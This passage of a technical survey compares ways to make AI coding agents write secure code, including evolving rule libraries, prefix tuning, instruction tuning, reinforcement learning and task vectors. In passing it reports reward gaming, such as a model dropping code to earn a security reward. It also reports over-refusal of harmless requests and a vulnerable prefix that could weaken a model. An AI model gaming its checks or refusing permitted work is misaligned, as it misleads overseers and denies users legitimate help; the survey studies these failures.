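Published principles usually contain only a statement, with nothing to limit which code it applies to. They also rarely mention what must keep working, which matters because security advice can make an agent too strict. Farinha's added requirements, for example, led to code that refused a benchmark's short password. In an early run by Guo and colleagues that started from model-written principles, the agent did worse than with no guidance because it learned to reject valid input.

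The agent in effect does its own retrieval instead of receiving the whole library at once. Its rules file contains an index, and the task prompt includes an instruction to open the relevant documents before writing any code.

PRECEPT improves the library in a loop of four phases: test, analyse, draft and decide. The history of one principle on redirects shows how they work. Many sites redirect visitors to an address contained in the link they clicked, for instance to return them to a page after they log in. If the site accepts any address, an attacker can send a link that begins with the real site's name but leads to a fake site.

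At first, the redirect principle contained only its published statement, and the agent's code redirected visitors to any site. Midway through the run, the principle included a check, but code that followed it still accepted `//evil.com`, which browsers treat as a different site because it starts with two slashes. A check that assumes any address starting with a slash is a page on the same site would make this mistake.

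In the test phase, PRECEPT runs the agent on all the training tasks and records which documents it opened, what it changed and which tests failed. The analysis phase then assigns each failure one of four causes:

- **Missing:** no principle covers the situation.
- **Unread:** a principle covers it, but the agent did not open the document before its first edit.
- **Misapplied:** the agent read the principle, but the check did not catch the danger.
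- **Too strict:** the agent enforced the principle where it should have allowed valid input.

The redirect failure was a misapplication, so the remedy was to edit the check. In the draft phase, PRECEPT wrote a revision that applies to any code whose redirect target comes from a request and doesn't mention the training task. Later revisions linked the principle to others and grouped redirects with URL parsing in the index. On 20 new redirect tasks, 79.8% of Codex's working code was secure without guidance, compared with 91.1% with the published principles and 99.0% with the final library.

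Separate instances of the same model do the analysis and drafting, so the improvement does not come from a stronger model's advice. The drafting instances tend to write rules that fit only one task. An automatic check flagged 147 of 338 drafts for details copied from training tasks, such as variable names, and PRECEPT sent these drafts back for rewriting.

### Deciding whether a revision helped

An agent's score varies from run to run even when nothing has changed. One unchanged library scored 70.0% on the training tasks at one step and 68.5% a few steps later. To separate real effects from such noise, the decide phase runs the agent again with the old and new libraries and compares the results task by task. This gives an average difference Δ and a standard error se, which estimates how much Δ might vary by chance. The rule uses three thresholds:

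- Δ is a gain if Δ > ½ se.
- Δ is clearly positive if Δ > 1.645 se.
- Δ is clearly negative if Δ < −1.645 se.

A revision to the text of a principle qualifies if it improves either pass@1 or the secure share of working code without a clearly negative effect on the other. It also qualifies if it has a clearly positive effect on the tasks it targets, does no clear harm elsewhere, and has no negative overall estimate.

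PRECEPT still rejects a qualifying revision if its effect on secure-pass@1 is clearly negative, either over all tasks or on its targets. It also rejects any revision that leaves pass@1 clearly more than three points below that of the agent with no library. Because the baseline is always the agent with no library, small losses of working code cannot accumulate unnoticed over many revisions.

Half a standard error is a low threshold, so some useless revisions pass. Using fresh runs reduces their number, because a task that failed partly through bad luck will tend to do better next time, whatever the library contains. In a test of an earlier version of the rule, revisions with no effect passed 68% of the time when the rule reused the runs that had exposed the failures, and 12% of the time when it used fresh runs.

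PRECEPT also keeps the measurements of rejected revisions so evidence can build up. One principle had led Qwen Code to put spaces between HTML elements, even inside lists, where the functional tests expected none. A revision added an exception for lists. PRECEPT first tested it together with a harmful revision and rejected both. On the second attempt, the overall effect was too small for PRECEPT to accept the revision. By the third attempt, the combined results showed a 57.4-point gain on the affected tasks, and PRECEPT accepted it.

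### Results on short Python tasks

Guo and colleagues tested PRECEPT with Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each agent built its own library on 507 training tasks from SeCodePLT, a benchmark of single Python functions with functional and security tests. The researchers then ran each agent ten times on 129 tasks from groups of related problems that it had not seen in training.

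| Agent | Pass@1, alone → with library | Secure-pass@1, alone → with library | Secure share of working code, alone → with library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 51.3% → 51.4% | 41.7% → 50.6% | 81.3% → 98.5% |
| Claude Code | 46.3% → 49.8% | 36.9% → 48.5% | 79.7% → 97.1% |
| Qwen Code | 45.0% → 48.9% | 36.9% → 47.8% | 81.9% → 97.8% |

The published principles that PRECEPT started from raised secure-pass@1 by at most 4.6 points, and none of those gains was statistically significant. So PRECEPT's gains came from rewriting the principles. The rewriting also reduced how often the same type of flaw returned in new sessions after an agent had fixed one, from 26.7% to 11.5%.

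The last column overstates the practical improvement, because about half of all attempts still did not work. The gain was also concentrated in a few kinds of task, and more than half of Codex's 8.9-point rise in secure-pass@1 came from ten tasks about one weakness, allocating resources such as memory without a limit. Codex never wrote secure code for these tasks on its own or with the published principles, but it did so in 68% of attempts once the library specified where a limit belonged and what to check. These tasks are strong evidence that a general principle can fail because it lacks those details.

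PRECEPT also did better than ACE, SkillOpt and RuleEvolve, three other methods that learn written guidance from experience. The best of them reached a secure share of 87.7%. But they learned from single model calls, while PRECEPT learned from complete agent runs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how PRECEPT revises its principles.

The results by weakness type also include a clear failure on some command-injection tasks. Codex's library had a principle, acquired from tasks about leaking information, that recommended Python's `str.format` for filling in templates. The principle also matched these command-injection tasks, whose templates mark the blanks with double braces. Python prints double braces as single braces, so `Hello, {{name}}!` became `Hello, {Alice}!`. Codex's pass@1 on those tasks fell from 69% to 46%, although all the code that still worked was secure. The acceptance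 rule did not prevent this because it considers all the training tasks together, so gains elsewhere can hide a loss on one type of task.

Building each of the three libraries took between 35,600 and 46,400 agent runs. Using one also roughly doubles the text the agent reads per task.

### Moving a library elsewhere

Agents could use each other's libraries with almost no loss. Between 96.5 and 98.5% of the working code was secure, whichever agent had produced the library. All three agents ran the same model, so this shows only that the libraries work across harnesses.

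The libraries transferred less evenly between models. The library learned on Qwen3.6 raised the share of Mistral Medium 3.5's working code that was secure from 81.9% to 97.3%, while pass@1 fell by about two points. Mistral's library raised Qwen3.6's share only from 81.9% to 86.5%, about as much as the published principles did. Guo and colleagues stopped updating both libraries after 17 steps for this comparison.

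Qwen Code's library, which came entirely from Python tasks, improved both pass@1 and the secure share of working code on CWEval's Python tasks. But on the nine JavaScript tasks, pass@1 fell from 86.7% to 60.0%, and it also fell in C and C++. RESCUE had no JavaScript in its collection either, yet it raised secure-pass@1 on CWEval's JavaScript tasks by 4 to 16 points, so code in an unfamiliar language does not always lose function. The two experiments used different models and methods, and neither explains why their results differ.

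PRECEPT also needs training tasks that include the right kinds of failure. Every weakness type in SeCodePLT's test tasks had also appeared in training. When Guo and colleagues trained a library on part of CWEval and tested it on weakness types absent from the training tasks, it did little better than the published principles.

### No gain in real repositories

Guo and colleagues then trained a library on 88 tasks from SusVibes, which uses real Python projects, and tested Codex on 48 SusVibes tasks from different projects. Codex's secure-pass@1 was 6.9% without guidance, with the new library, and with the library from the short Python tasks. With the published principles it was 5.6%. These results show no sign of a large effect, but they come from one short training run with one agent, and a smaller effect would not have been visible.

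One reason is that writing secure code in an established project often requires knowing that project. The template engine Jinja, for example, had a flaw in the code that writes HTML attributes. Codex followed the general principle and escaped the attributes' values, but the vulnerability was in their names, where a space lets an attacker add a second attribute that can run code in the visitor's browser. In about half of the 30 test tasks where Codex wrote working but insecure code with the new library, a secure solution required knowing how the project enforces security.

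Such knowledge is hard to learn from a mixed set of projects. During training on SusVibes, 98% of the security findings each concerned only one task, compared with 70% on the short Python tasks. A revision that secures one task out of 88 raises the score by about one point at most, too little to distinguish from chance. The test tasks came from other projects, so a lesson about one training project could not have helped with them.

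Codex also made little use of the library. It made a median of 108 tool calls per task, compared with 9 on the short tasks, and the library accounted for 0.11% of the text it read, down from 5.6% on the short tasks. On 10 of the 30 insecure tasks, it never opened a library document. On the other 20, it went back to a library document after its first edit only four times, so it made most of its changes long after it had last read a principle.

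Guo and colleagues plan to show the agent the relevant principles at each edit. If that makes the code more secure, the guidance had been too far from the edits. If not, the agent probably lacks knowledge of the project, and the principles would have to come from the project's own validators, permission checks and past repairs.

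## The case for training secure coding into the model

Codex never opened the PRECEPT library that was meant to help it in a third of the repository tasks where it wrote working but insecure code. Supporters of training want secure coding to be a default that does not depend on what the agent reads. Such a default takes up no context and also protects users who do not know to ask for secure code.

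Ordinary training does little to make a model more likely to write the safe version of the download page. Public code contains both safe and unsafe versions, and both earn the same reward for passing functional tests. Training for security therefore needs a signal that distinguishes them. Researchers first built that signal from pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs, and later from scores for the model's own attempts.

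### A learned prefix

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, an early method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead trains a short series of vectors called a prefix. The prefix adds about 0.1% to the model's parameters. Its vectors have the same form as the internal states that a model computes as it reads text, so it works like an opening instruction that is learned through training rather than written in words. SVEN therefore falls between prompting and fine-tuning.

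The training data are pairs of functions from GitHub, one from just before a security fix and one from just after. He and Vechev reasoned that only the edited code makes a program safe or unsafe. In the download page, that is the single line that sends the file. They train one prefix for secure code and another for vulnerable code, and both minimise

L = L_LM + w₁ L_CT + w₂ L_KL.

The first two terms apply only to the edited code. L_LM falls as the matching prefix (the secure one, for a repaired program) makes the edited code more likely. L_CT compares the two prefixes:

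L_CT = −Σ log [ P(xₜ | c) / (P(xₜ | c) + P(xₜ | ¬c)) ],

where xₜ is a token (a word or part of one), c is the matching prefix and ¬c is the other. This term is small when the edit is much likelier with the matching prefix. L_KL applies to the unedited code and grows as the model's predictions drift away from those it makes without a prefix, which helps to preserve function. The constants w₁ and w₂ set the balance.

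A CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote secure code 92.3% of the time with the secure prefix, up from 59.1%, as judged by CodeQL. The vulnerable prefix lowered that rate to 36.8%, so a malicious supplier could use the same technique to weaken a model. The model did about as well as before on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems.

But separate benchmarks for security and function can hide losses. In *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2026) reran SVEN on six newer models and checked each program for both security and function. With SVEN, five of the six models produced working code less often. Secure-pass@1 still rose by 4 to 9 points on five models, but fell from 57.6% to 49.4% on the smallest.

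*A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared SVEN with six other ways of training a small add-on while the original weights stay fixed. It used eight older code models and 140,668 snippets of Python that had passed static analyzers. The best method was prompt-tuning, which learns vectors only for the start of the input. On the largest model, it raised the share of outputs that compiled and passed the security checks from 67.3% to 80.9%.

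The improvement depended heavily on the type of flaw. Prompt-tuning and prefix-tuning reduced command and SQL injection by about 92% but had little effect on path traversal and hard-coded passwords. Lee and colleagues think the add-ons learn recognisable patterns in code and work less well where safety depends on context. A safe database query looks much the same in every project, but whether a download page is safe depends on which folder the project means to expose.

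Training contributed little to their highest figure, 87.7%. That result came at a high temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random, and the untuned model already reached 80.2% at the same setting. At temperature zero, prompt-tuning made six of the eight models worse.

### Training on safe and unsafe versions of the same code

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) introduced SafeCoder, which changes the model's weights. It adds security to instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from examples to carry out requests. According to Wang and colleagues, its loss has three parts. One makes good answers to ordinary requests more likely, another makes secure code more likely, and the third makes the vulnerable version less likely. A model trained this way would learn both to write the safe download page and to avoid the unsafe one.

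Across 60 test scenarios, models trained with SafeCoder wrote secure code about 90% of the time, roughly 30% above the same models without it. They kept their scores on general tests of coding and knowledge, so *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* calls the method "security-for-free".

ProSec, which Xu and colleagues published later in 2024, uses synthetic flaws and their repairs because real ones are hard to collect. It uses preference optimization to train the model to rate the repaired code above the vulnerable version, rather than only imitate the repair.

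### Scoring the model's own attempts

Pairs of programs teach a model from mistakes that may not be its own, whereas reinforcement learning scores the code that the model itself writes. A common method, GRPO, has the model answer the same prompt several times and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is its reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every answer gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

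The reward has to cover both security and function, and simply adding the two causes trouble. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use

R = 0.6 R_func + 0.4 R_sec.

In the pilot of 20 programming problems, three of the four trained models passed no tests, yet their average reward was 0.40, the amount the security term contributes on its own. The static analyzer flagged no issues in any program, so the pilot could not show a security gain.

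Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, multiply the two instead. Their system, SecCoderX, scores security with a reward model, a separate language model that they trained to look for a specified CWE type and explain its reasoning. Writing functional tests for thousands of new tasks would be expensive, so the reward uses resemblance to the code that the model wrote before this training as a substitute. The formula is

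r = r_format + r_vul + r_len + r_vul · r_len · (1 + r_ast).

- r_format is 1 if the answer marks its code correctly and 0 if not.
- r_vul is 2 if the reward model finds the code secure and 0 if not.
- r_len is 1 if the code is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30 to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise.
- r_ast runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the structure of the code matches the original.

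If the model repairs its download page with a small change and the structural similarity is 0.8, the reward is 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. If it repeats the vulnerable page, the last term is zero and the reward is 2. An empty answer contains no vulnerability, but its length makes the reward 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3. This keeps the model from scoring well by writing nothing, the easiest way to avoid vulnerabilities. However, the reward is calculated without running the code, so a repair that looks right but does not work can earn the full amount.

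Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's share of secure code across two benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 54.0%, while its functionality score fell from 57.3% to 56.3%. A combined measure, which gives secure code credit in proportion to how well it works, rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. Two other models gained 2.0 and 3.5 points on that measure. These gains are small, and one benchmark had no tests, so a language model judged whether the code worked.

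The reward model's errors may limit what this training can achieve. On labelled code, it missed about a fifth of the vulnerable examples, and about 40% of the code it flagged was safe.

### Adding a security direction to the weights

Wang and colleagues obtained larger gains by doing arithmetic on the weights. Their method, SecVecCoder, fine-tunes one copy of a model to prefer secure code and another to prefer vulnerable code. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives two task vectors, τ_sec and τ_insec, which record how far every weight moved. The final model is

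W = W_base + τ_sec − θ τ_insec.

The constant θ determines how strongly the formula pushes the model away from insecure code. Wang and colleagues settled on 1.5 and found that very high values harm the code's functionality.

The method depends on the two copies moving in different directions, which ordinary imitation does not achieve. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.58, presumably because both copies were mostly learning how to write this sort of function. Wang and colleagues therefore used localized preference optimization, which focuses on the tokens where the two versions of a program differ. Apart from a small term that preserves the shared code, the secure copy minimises

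−log σ(β(s⁺ − s⁻) − γ).

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the log-probabilities of the differing tokens in the secure and vulnerable versions, each divided by the program's length. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets the scale, and γ is the margin by which the secure version should score higher. The vulnerable copy learns the reverse preference. With this loss, the similarity dropped to −0.52.

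Secure-pass@1 rose for all six models on 17 short CodeGuard+ tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 60.0% to 96.0%, but DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B rose only from 66.1% to 68.2%, below the 79.3% it reached with SafeCoder. Wang and colleagues chose θ by its average score on those same 17 tasks, so the results are somewhat inflated.

Training each model took less than two hours on one graphics processor, compared with 7 to 17 hours for SafeCoder. The finished model runs about as fast as the original, whereas SVEN's prefix slowed Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by about a fifth.

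### PurpCode, which trains on written rules

The methods so far teach security without stating any principles. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model will generalise better if it learns the rules explicitly. It adapts deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches a model a written safety policy and then trains it to apply that policy.

The first stage, rule learning, begins with a long prompt that accompanies each coding request. The prompt has instructions for the model to work out what the user wants, plan the code and check each part of the plan for risks. It also includes a general policy that forbids vulnerable code and help with cyberattacks, and hints about the weaknesses that the request tends to produce, with examples of bad and good code. For a request to load a YAML file, the model should mention improper input validation in its reasoning and choose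 the library's safe reader.

The model writes eight answers to each request, and automatic checks filter them. Liu and colleagues then fine-tune the model on one passing answer, including its reasoning. They remove the hints from the prompt, leaving only the request and a short version of the general policy, so the model has to supply the relevant rule itself to reproduce the answer.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains the model on a larger set of requests. Each response must contain an analysis followed by an answer. Amazon's static analyzer CodeGuru checks the code for security, and functional tests check the answers to a separate set of ordinary programming problems. A response that fails any check gets no reward. The checks cover the format of the analysis and the quality of the result, but not whether the analysis cites the right rule.

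During development, the model learned to leave out code, because an answer without code is always secure. Liu and colleagues responded by reserving the full reward of 1 for secure answers that contain code. They gave refusals 0.8, since some requests are malicious. On a security task considered alone, refusing still earns a higher expected reward whenever the model has less than an 80% chance of writing secure code. Other training questions counter this incentive by penalising needless refusals.

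The results for the 32-billion-parameter version show what each stage contributed:

| Benchmark and measure | Original model | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec, secure | 29.2% | 71.4% | 94.8% |
| CyberSecEval, secure | 64.8% | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| CWEval in Python, works and secure | 40.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| HumanEval+, works | 83.5% | 81.1% | 83.5% |
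| MBPP+, works | 75.1% | 74.9% | 74.1% |

The CyberSecEval figures come from CodeGuru, the same analyzer that supplied the reward, so part of that gain could come from the model learning to pass CodeGuru's checks without writing safer code. The much larger gain on CodeLMSec is more convincing because that benchmark uses a different analyzer, CodeQL. Neither benchmark checks whether the code works. On CWEval, which does, the gain was only 8 points. All the CWEval scores are multiples of 4%, which suggests that there were 25 tasks and that the gain amounts to two of them.

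PurpCode's training covered only Python, yet its CyberSecEval scores rose in all eight languages tested, including from 48.5% to 83.0% in Java and from 56.4% to 66.1% in C. By contrast, PRECEPT's Python library reduced the amount of working JavaScript, although the two results are only loosely comparable because CyberSecEval doesn't test whether code works.

PurpCode no longer needs the specific hints at inference, which would be the hardest rules to fit into a prompt because the CWE catalogue has 943 entries. But the short general policy stayed in the system prompt during both training and evaluation, so the scores do not show how the model would perform without it. The policy may cue the habit that training created.

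Liu and colleagues gave every model in their comparison that same policy. On CodeLMSec, a model given only the policy wrote secure code 29.2% of the time, compared with 94.8% for one also trained on the rules. This is strong evidence that training can make code more secure than a general policy in the prompt does alone, at least as measured by a static analyzer.

### Lost function and mistaken refusals

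A model can also look secure because it has become less useful. Liu and colleagues compared three training methods on the same 14-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark and measure | Original | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec, secure | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 98.4% |
| CWEval in Python, works and secure | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| HumanEval+, works | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
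| CyberSecEval, harmless requests answered | 90.1% | 26.3% | 94.3% | 97.9% |

The SafeCoder model nearly matches PurpCode on CodeLMSec, but it failed to give an appropriate answer to almost three quarters of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and it wrote far less working code. Liu and colleagues conclude that its security depends largely on refusing too much.

PurpCode avoided both problems. To test whether models seemed secure only because they refused requests, Liu and colleagues also wrote 589 harmless coding requests containing alarming phrases, and gave credit only for answers with secure code. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 83.9% on these before either training method was applied, 97.3% with PurpCode, and 51.1% with SafeCoder.

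SafeCoder did better when Wang and colleagues tested it. It raised secure-pass@1 on all six of their models, though pass@1 fell by 3 to 7 points on five of them. A likely reason for the difference is that SafeCoder is meant to be part of a model's instruction tuning. Liu and colleagues applied it to a model that had already been instruction-tuned, which may have replaced good behavior with worse. When Wu and colleagues did the same with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, its HumanEval+ score fell from 79.9% to 62.1%. The older CodeLlama-7B, which had more to gain from new instruction tuning, improved from 26.0% to 34.9%.

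The evidence on ProSec conflicts too. It slightly improved functionality in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but in Wu and colleagues' experiment it lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval+ score to 59.5% and its functional score on security tasks from 57.3% to 37.2%. The two experiments used different models, and a ProSec researcher helped Liu and colleagues with the setup, so the method may be easy to get wrong. PurpCode and SecCoderX show that models can be trained for security without losing much functionality, but a model developer would still have to test each newly trained model for such losses.

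### Data, access and new flaws

Good training pairs of vulnerable and fixed code are scarce. He and Vechev inspected security fixes by hand and kept 803 pairs covering nine CWE types. One of their source datasets labelled a change as a path traversal fix because its description contained the words "path" and "fix", but the change only altered a directory name. Adding about 19 times as many uninspected pairs made SVEN worse at generating both secure and functionally correct code.

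Later researchers got around the shortage by generating their data. Liu and colleagues collected 91,974 snippets, kept the 7,288 in which CodeGuru confirmed a vulnerability, and turned these into 69,000 requests that tend to produce similar flaws. The snippets cover 90 CWE types. Wu and colleagues made 24,000 requests from datasets built for detecting vulnerabilities. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to score attempts, though not a reference answer for each request. Reliable scoring is now what is scarce. CodeGuru has 131 documented detectors for Python, and code with a flaw that none of them detects earns the full reward.

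Access is a harder problem for most developers. Even SVEN requires its user to be able to train on the target model, which rules out closed models. Supporters can reply that the model's maker only has to do the training once, and all its customers then benefit, including those who would never write a security rule.

Training can teach a model general habits such as safe file handling, but not the rules of a particular project, such as which employees may see a customer's address, because only the people behind that project know them. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, agents did worst on tasks that depended on such project-specific rules.

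People also keep discovering flaws after a model's training ends. The nearest evidence on whether security training carries over to new flaws comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested SecVecCoder on 12 tasks from four CWE types absent from its training data. Secure-pass@1 rose on all six models, by 2.0 to 39.1 points, but most of that gain came from the models writing working code more often. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, pass@1 rose from 41.7% to 80.8%, while the secure share of working code rose only from 88.0% to 93.8%. On StarCoder2-7B, the secure share fell from 98.3% to 81.2%.

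These four CWE types are also old and well documented, so the original models had probably seen plenty of code that avoids them. But when a new flaw is discovered in a popular library, the model may have already learned the dangerous call as the normal way to do the job. Methods that need little compute, such as task vectors, could produce a corrected model sooner, but the developer would still have to test and release it, which takes longer than adding a line to a rules file.

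## Direct comparisons of prompting, fine-tuning and outside checks

Few researchers have compared written security instructions with fine-tuning on the same tasks, and no method is best in every comparison. Fine-tuning leads by a wide margin when a static analyzer scores the code and the test tasks match the training data, but that lead disappears when the code also has to work. When every method gets the same number of model calls, most do no better than generating several versions of the code and keeping the one that scores best on automatic checks. This last result supports the view that reliability comes mainly from checking the finished code.

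### Fine-tuning against three kinds of prompt

Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*. They took ten unfinished Python programs from an earlier study, each with a gap where a particular weakness, such as path traversal, tends to appear, and translated them into JavaScript, Java and Go. Five models from 2025 filled each gap ten times, and 40 to 90% of the drafts contained a weakness, depending on the model and language.

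The researchers then tried three ways of prompting for safer code:

- **Negative example:** they showed the model an insecure draft and told it not to write code like that.
- **Checklist:** they asked again with a fixed list of practices, such as validating input and preventing buffer overflows. (The study calls this chain-of-thought prompting.)
- **Meta prompting:** they had the model write its own prompt for secure coding and added that prompt to the task.

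To test fine-tuning, the researchers trained a small add-on for each model on secure programs they had written by hand, then gave the model the original request with no security advice. OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5, so this test covered only the other four models.

The score weights each weakness by its severity, rated from 0 to 10 based on known vulnerabilities of the same type. The improvement is (S_raw − S_new) / S_raw, where S_raw is the total severity in the original drafts and S_new is the total in the new code. The table gives the average over the four languages.

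| Model | Negative example | Checklist | Meta prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 50% | 69% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 40% | 59% | 81% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 43% | 56% | 76% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 14% | 40% | 53% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 50% | 65% | not available |

Fine-tuning performed best overall on all four models. Meta prompting did better in only a few combinations of model and language. With GPT-4.1 in Python, for example, meta prompting reduced severity by 88% and fine-tuning reduced it by 83%.

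Fine-tuning also tended to introduce new types of weakness less often, in 7.5 to 15% of the 40 combinations of scenario and language, compared with 12.5 to 33% for meta prompting on the same models. Some of the new flaws came from the models' attempts to make the code secure. The models added input checks based on regular expressions (patterns for matching text), some so inefficient that an attacker could stall the server with a carefully chosen input.

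### What the fine-tuned models had already seen

The researchers fine-tuned on secure solutions to the same ten scenarios they used for the test. A model that memorised those solutions would score well without learning anything about security in general. The prompts contained no solutions, and according to the study, prompting starts from an insecure draft that the model has to fix, so the comparison favours fine-tuning.

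The fine-tuned models still wrote code with some of the flaws. Path traversal findings fell by 87% for Gemini but by only 62% for GPT-4.1, although the training data included safe ways to handle file paths.

The scoring also favours fine-tuning. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues used CodeQL to confirm that their training programs were free of weaknesses, then used it as the main way to score the results, along with a script for Go and a manual check. Some CodeQL findings are easy to prevent through training. For example, CodeQL counts a placeholder such as `passwd="yourpassword"` as a hard-coded password, and hard-coded passwords made up 28% of the weaknesses in the Java drafts. A few training examples that read the password from elsewhere might be enough to remove most of them.

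Nobody ran the code, so a fine-tuned model could also have improved its score by leaving out the feature that caused a warning.

The comparison among the prompts is more trustworthy, because none of them had this advantage. Showing a model its own bad code helped least, and on every model, a prompt that the model wrote for itself beat the researchers' fixed checklist. The study also shows that teams can fine-tune some closed models through their makers' services. If a team's future tasks closely resemble examples it can write now, the large improvement from fine-tuning may carry over. A team with more varied work would need to test the fine-tuned model on scenarios that weren't in the training data.

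### How much a missing functional test can hide

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), which Kadam cites on how far analyzers overstate security, re-tested three published defences on Python tasks whose tests check both function and security. SVEN trains a prefix, and SafeCoder fine-tunes the model. PromSec has GPT-3.5 write code, repairs whatever an analyzer flags, and infers a better prompt from the repaired code, repeating the process until the warnings clear or it reaches a set number of rounds.

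| Defence | CodeQL finds no weakness | Passes the tests | Does not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

In one case PromSec had to write a function that reads data from a web request. Its version was written for the wrong kind of request object and crashed as soon as it ran. CodeQL, a second analyzer and GPT-4o all classified the code as secure.

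The abstract presents the last column, 37 to 60%, as the share of "secure" outputs that did not work. The figures are actually shares of all the outputs the researchers expected, but many of the "secure" outputs still did not work. If 98.5% of PromSec's outputs satisfied CodeQL and 60% did not work, then at least 58.5% satisfied CodeQL but did not work, which is at least 59% of the outputs that CodeQL cleared. The same calculation, leaving out requests that produced no code, gives at least 50% for SVEN and 44% for SafeCoder.

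Tessa and colleagues also altered the text around each task, as a careless colleague or an attacker might. On SVEN's original measure, SVEN's share of secure code fell by up to 13 points from 93.7%, and SafeCoder's fell by up to 8 points from 89.0%. This weakens one of the main arguments for training, which is that trained behavior does not depend on what the model reads. In the stricter evaluation, which used two of the alterations, only 1.3 to 4.8% of outputs still passed the tests.

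The paper also reports a stricter count of code that satisfied every analyzer and every test. Those figures are higher than the figures for the tests alone, which is impossible, so the test results are safer to use. The underlying models throughout the study are old and small by current standards, and the joint evaluation did not include the same models without a defence. The evaluation therefore shows that most code was broken or insecure with the defences in place, but not whether the defences made it better or worse.

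### Prompts and training on the same model

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) supplied that missing baseline in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey with its own experiments. They compared an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, prompted to write secure code with versions of the same model trained by SafeCoder and PurpCode. They also tested self-criticism, in which the model looks for problems in its own code and then rewrites it. On a closed model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, they tested the same prompting methods and the Codex harness, which lets the model work with files and run commands.

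All the code faced functional tests and real attacks, on CWEval's 119 short tasks in five languages and on BaxBench.

| Model and method | CWEval: works | CWEval: works and secure | BaxBench: works | BaxBench: works and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B alone | 68.9% | 41.2% | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| with security prompt | 68.1% | 42.9% | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| with self-criticism | 48.7% | 37.0% | 13.5% | 7.4% |
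| trained with SafeCoder | 65.5% | 40.3% | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| trained with PurpCode | 51.3% | 30.3% | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini alone | 84.9% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 34.2% |
| with security prompt | 82.4% | 72.3% | 53.8% | 38.3% |
| with self-criticism | 59.7% | 57.1% | 38.5% | 30.6% |
| in the Codex harness | 96.6% | 91.6% | 58.2% | 41.8% |

On Qwen2.5-14B, prompting did better on one benchmark and fine-tuning on the other. On CWEval, the security prompt finished two tasks ahead of the unaided model and three ahead of SafeCoder, the fine-tuning method. SafeCoder did best on BaxBench, partly because more of its back ends worked. Each task was attempted only once, so the small differences could easily be due to chance.

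PurpCode's drop on CWEval is larger, entirely because much less of its code worked after training. About 59% of the working code was secure both before and after. PurpCode's developers had reported a small gain on CWEval's Python tasks. They trained only on Python, so the other four languages may explain part of the difference.

The security prompt helped the stronger model much more. With the prompt, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini passed the security test on 20 CWEval tasks it had failed without it, and failed on 6 it had passed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the gains came on tasks where the code had already worked, so the prompt mainly led the model to add a missing defence.

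Self-criticism raised the secure share of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's working code on CWEval from 71% to 96%, but it broke so many programs that fewer were both working and secure. In one task, the model switched to a more modern encryption mode, and the program that had to decrypt the result could no longer read it. The results were similar when Patir and colleagues put the principles relevant to each task in the prompt. Averaged over both benchmarks, the secure share rose by 12.4 points, while secure-pass@1 fell by 1.1 points.

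The Codex harness had by far the best results. Patir and colleagues attribute them to better software construction, since the agent could run its code but never saw the results of the attacks. That explains why more programs worked, but less clearly why the secure share of working code on CWEval also rose, from 71% to 95%. Running and correcting code also takes many more model calls than answering once, and extra calls alone can raise a score.

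### Why the number of calls matters

Suppose a single attempt at the download page has a 30% chance of being both working and secure. With another technique, the model would draft the page, criticise it, rewrite it and make a final correction. This uses four calls and succeeds 50% of the time, which appears to be a gain of 20 points.

The same four calls could have produced four separate versions of the page. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A program called a ranker then has to choose one without being told which are good. If it picks a good version two-thirds of the time when there is one, the success rate is 0.76 × 2/3, or about 51%. So the technique did no better than repeated attempts with the same number of calls.

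This alternative is called best-of-n sampling. With n attempts, each with a chance p of success, and a ranker that finds a good version with probability q when one exists, the success rate is

q × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

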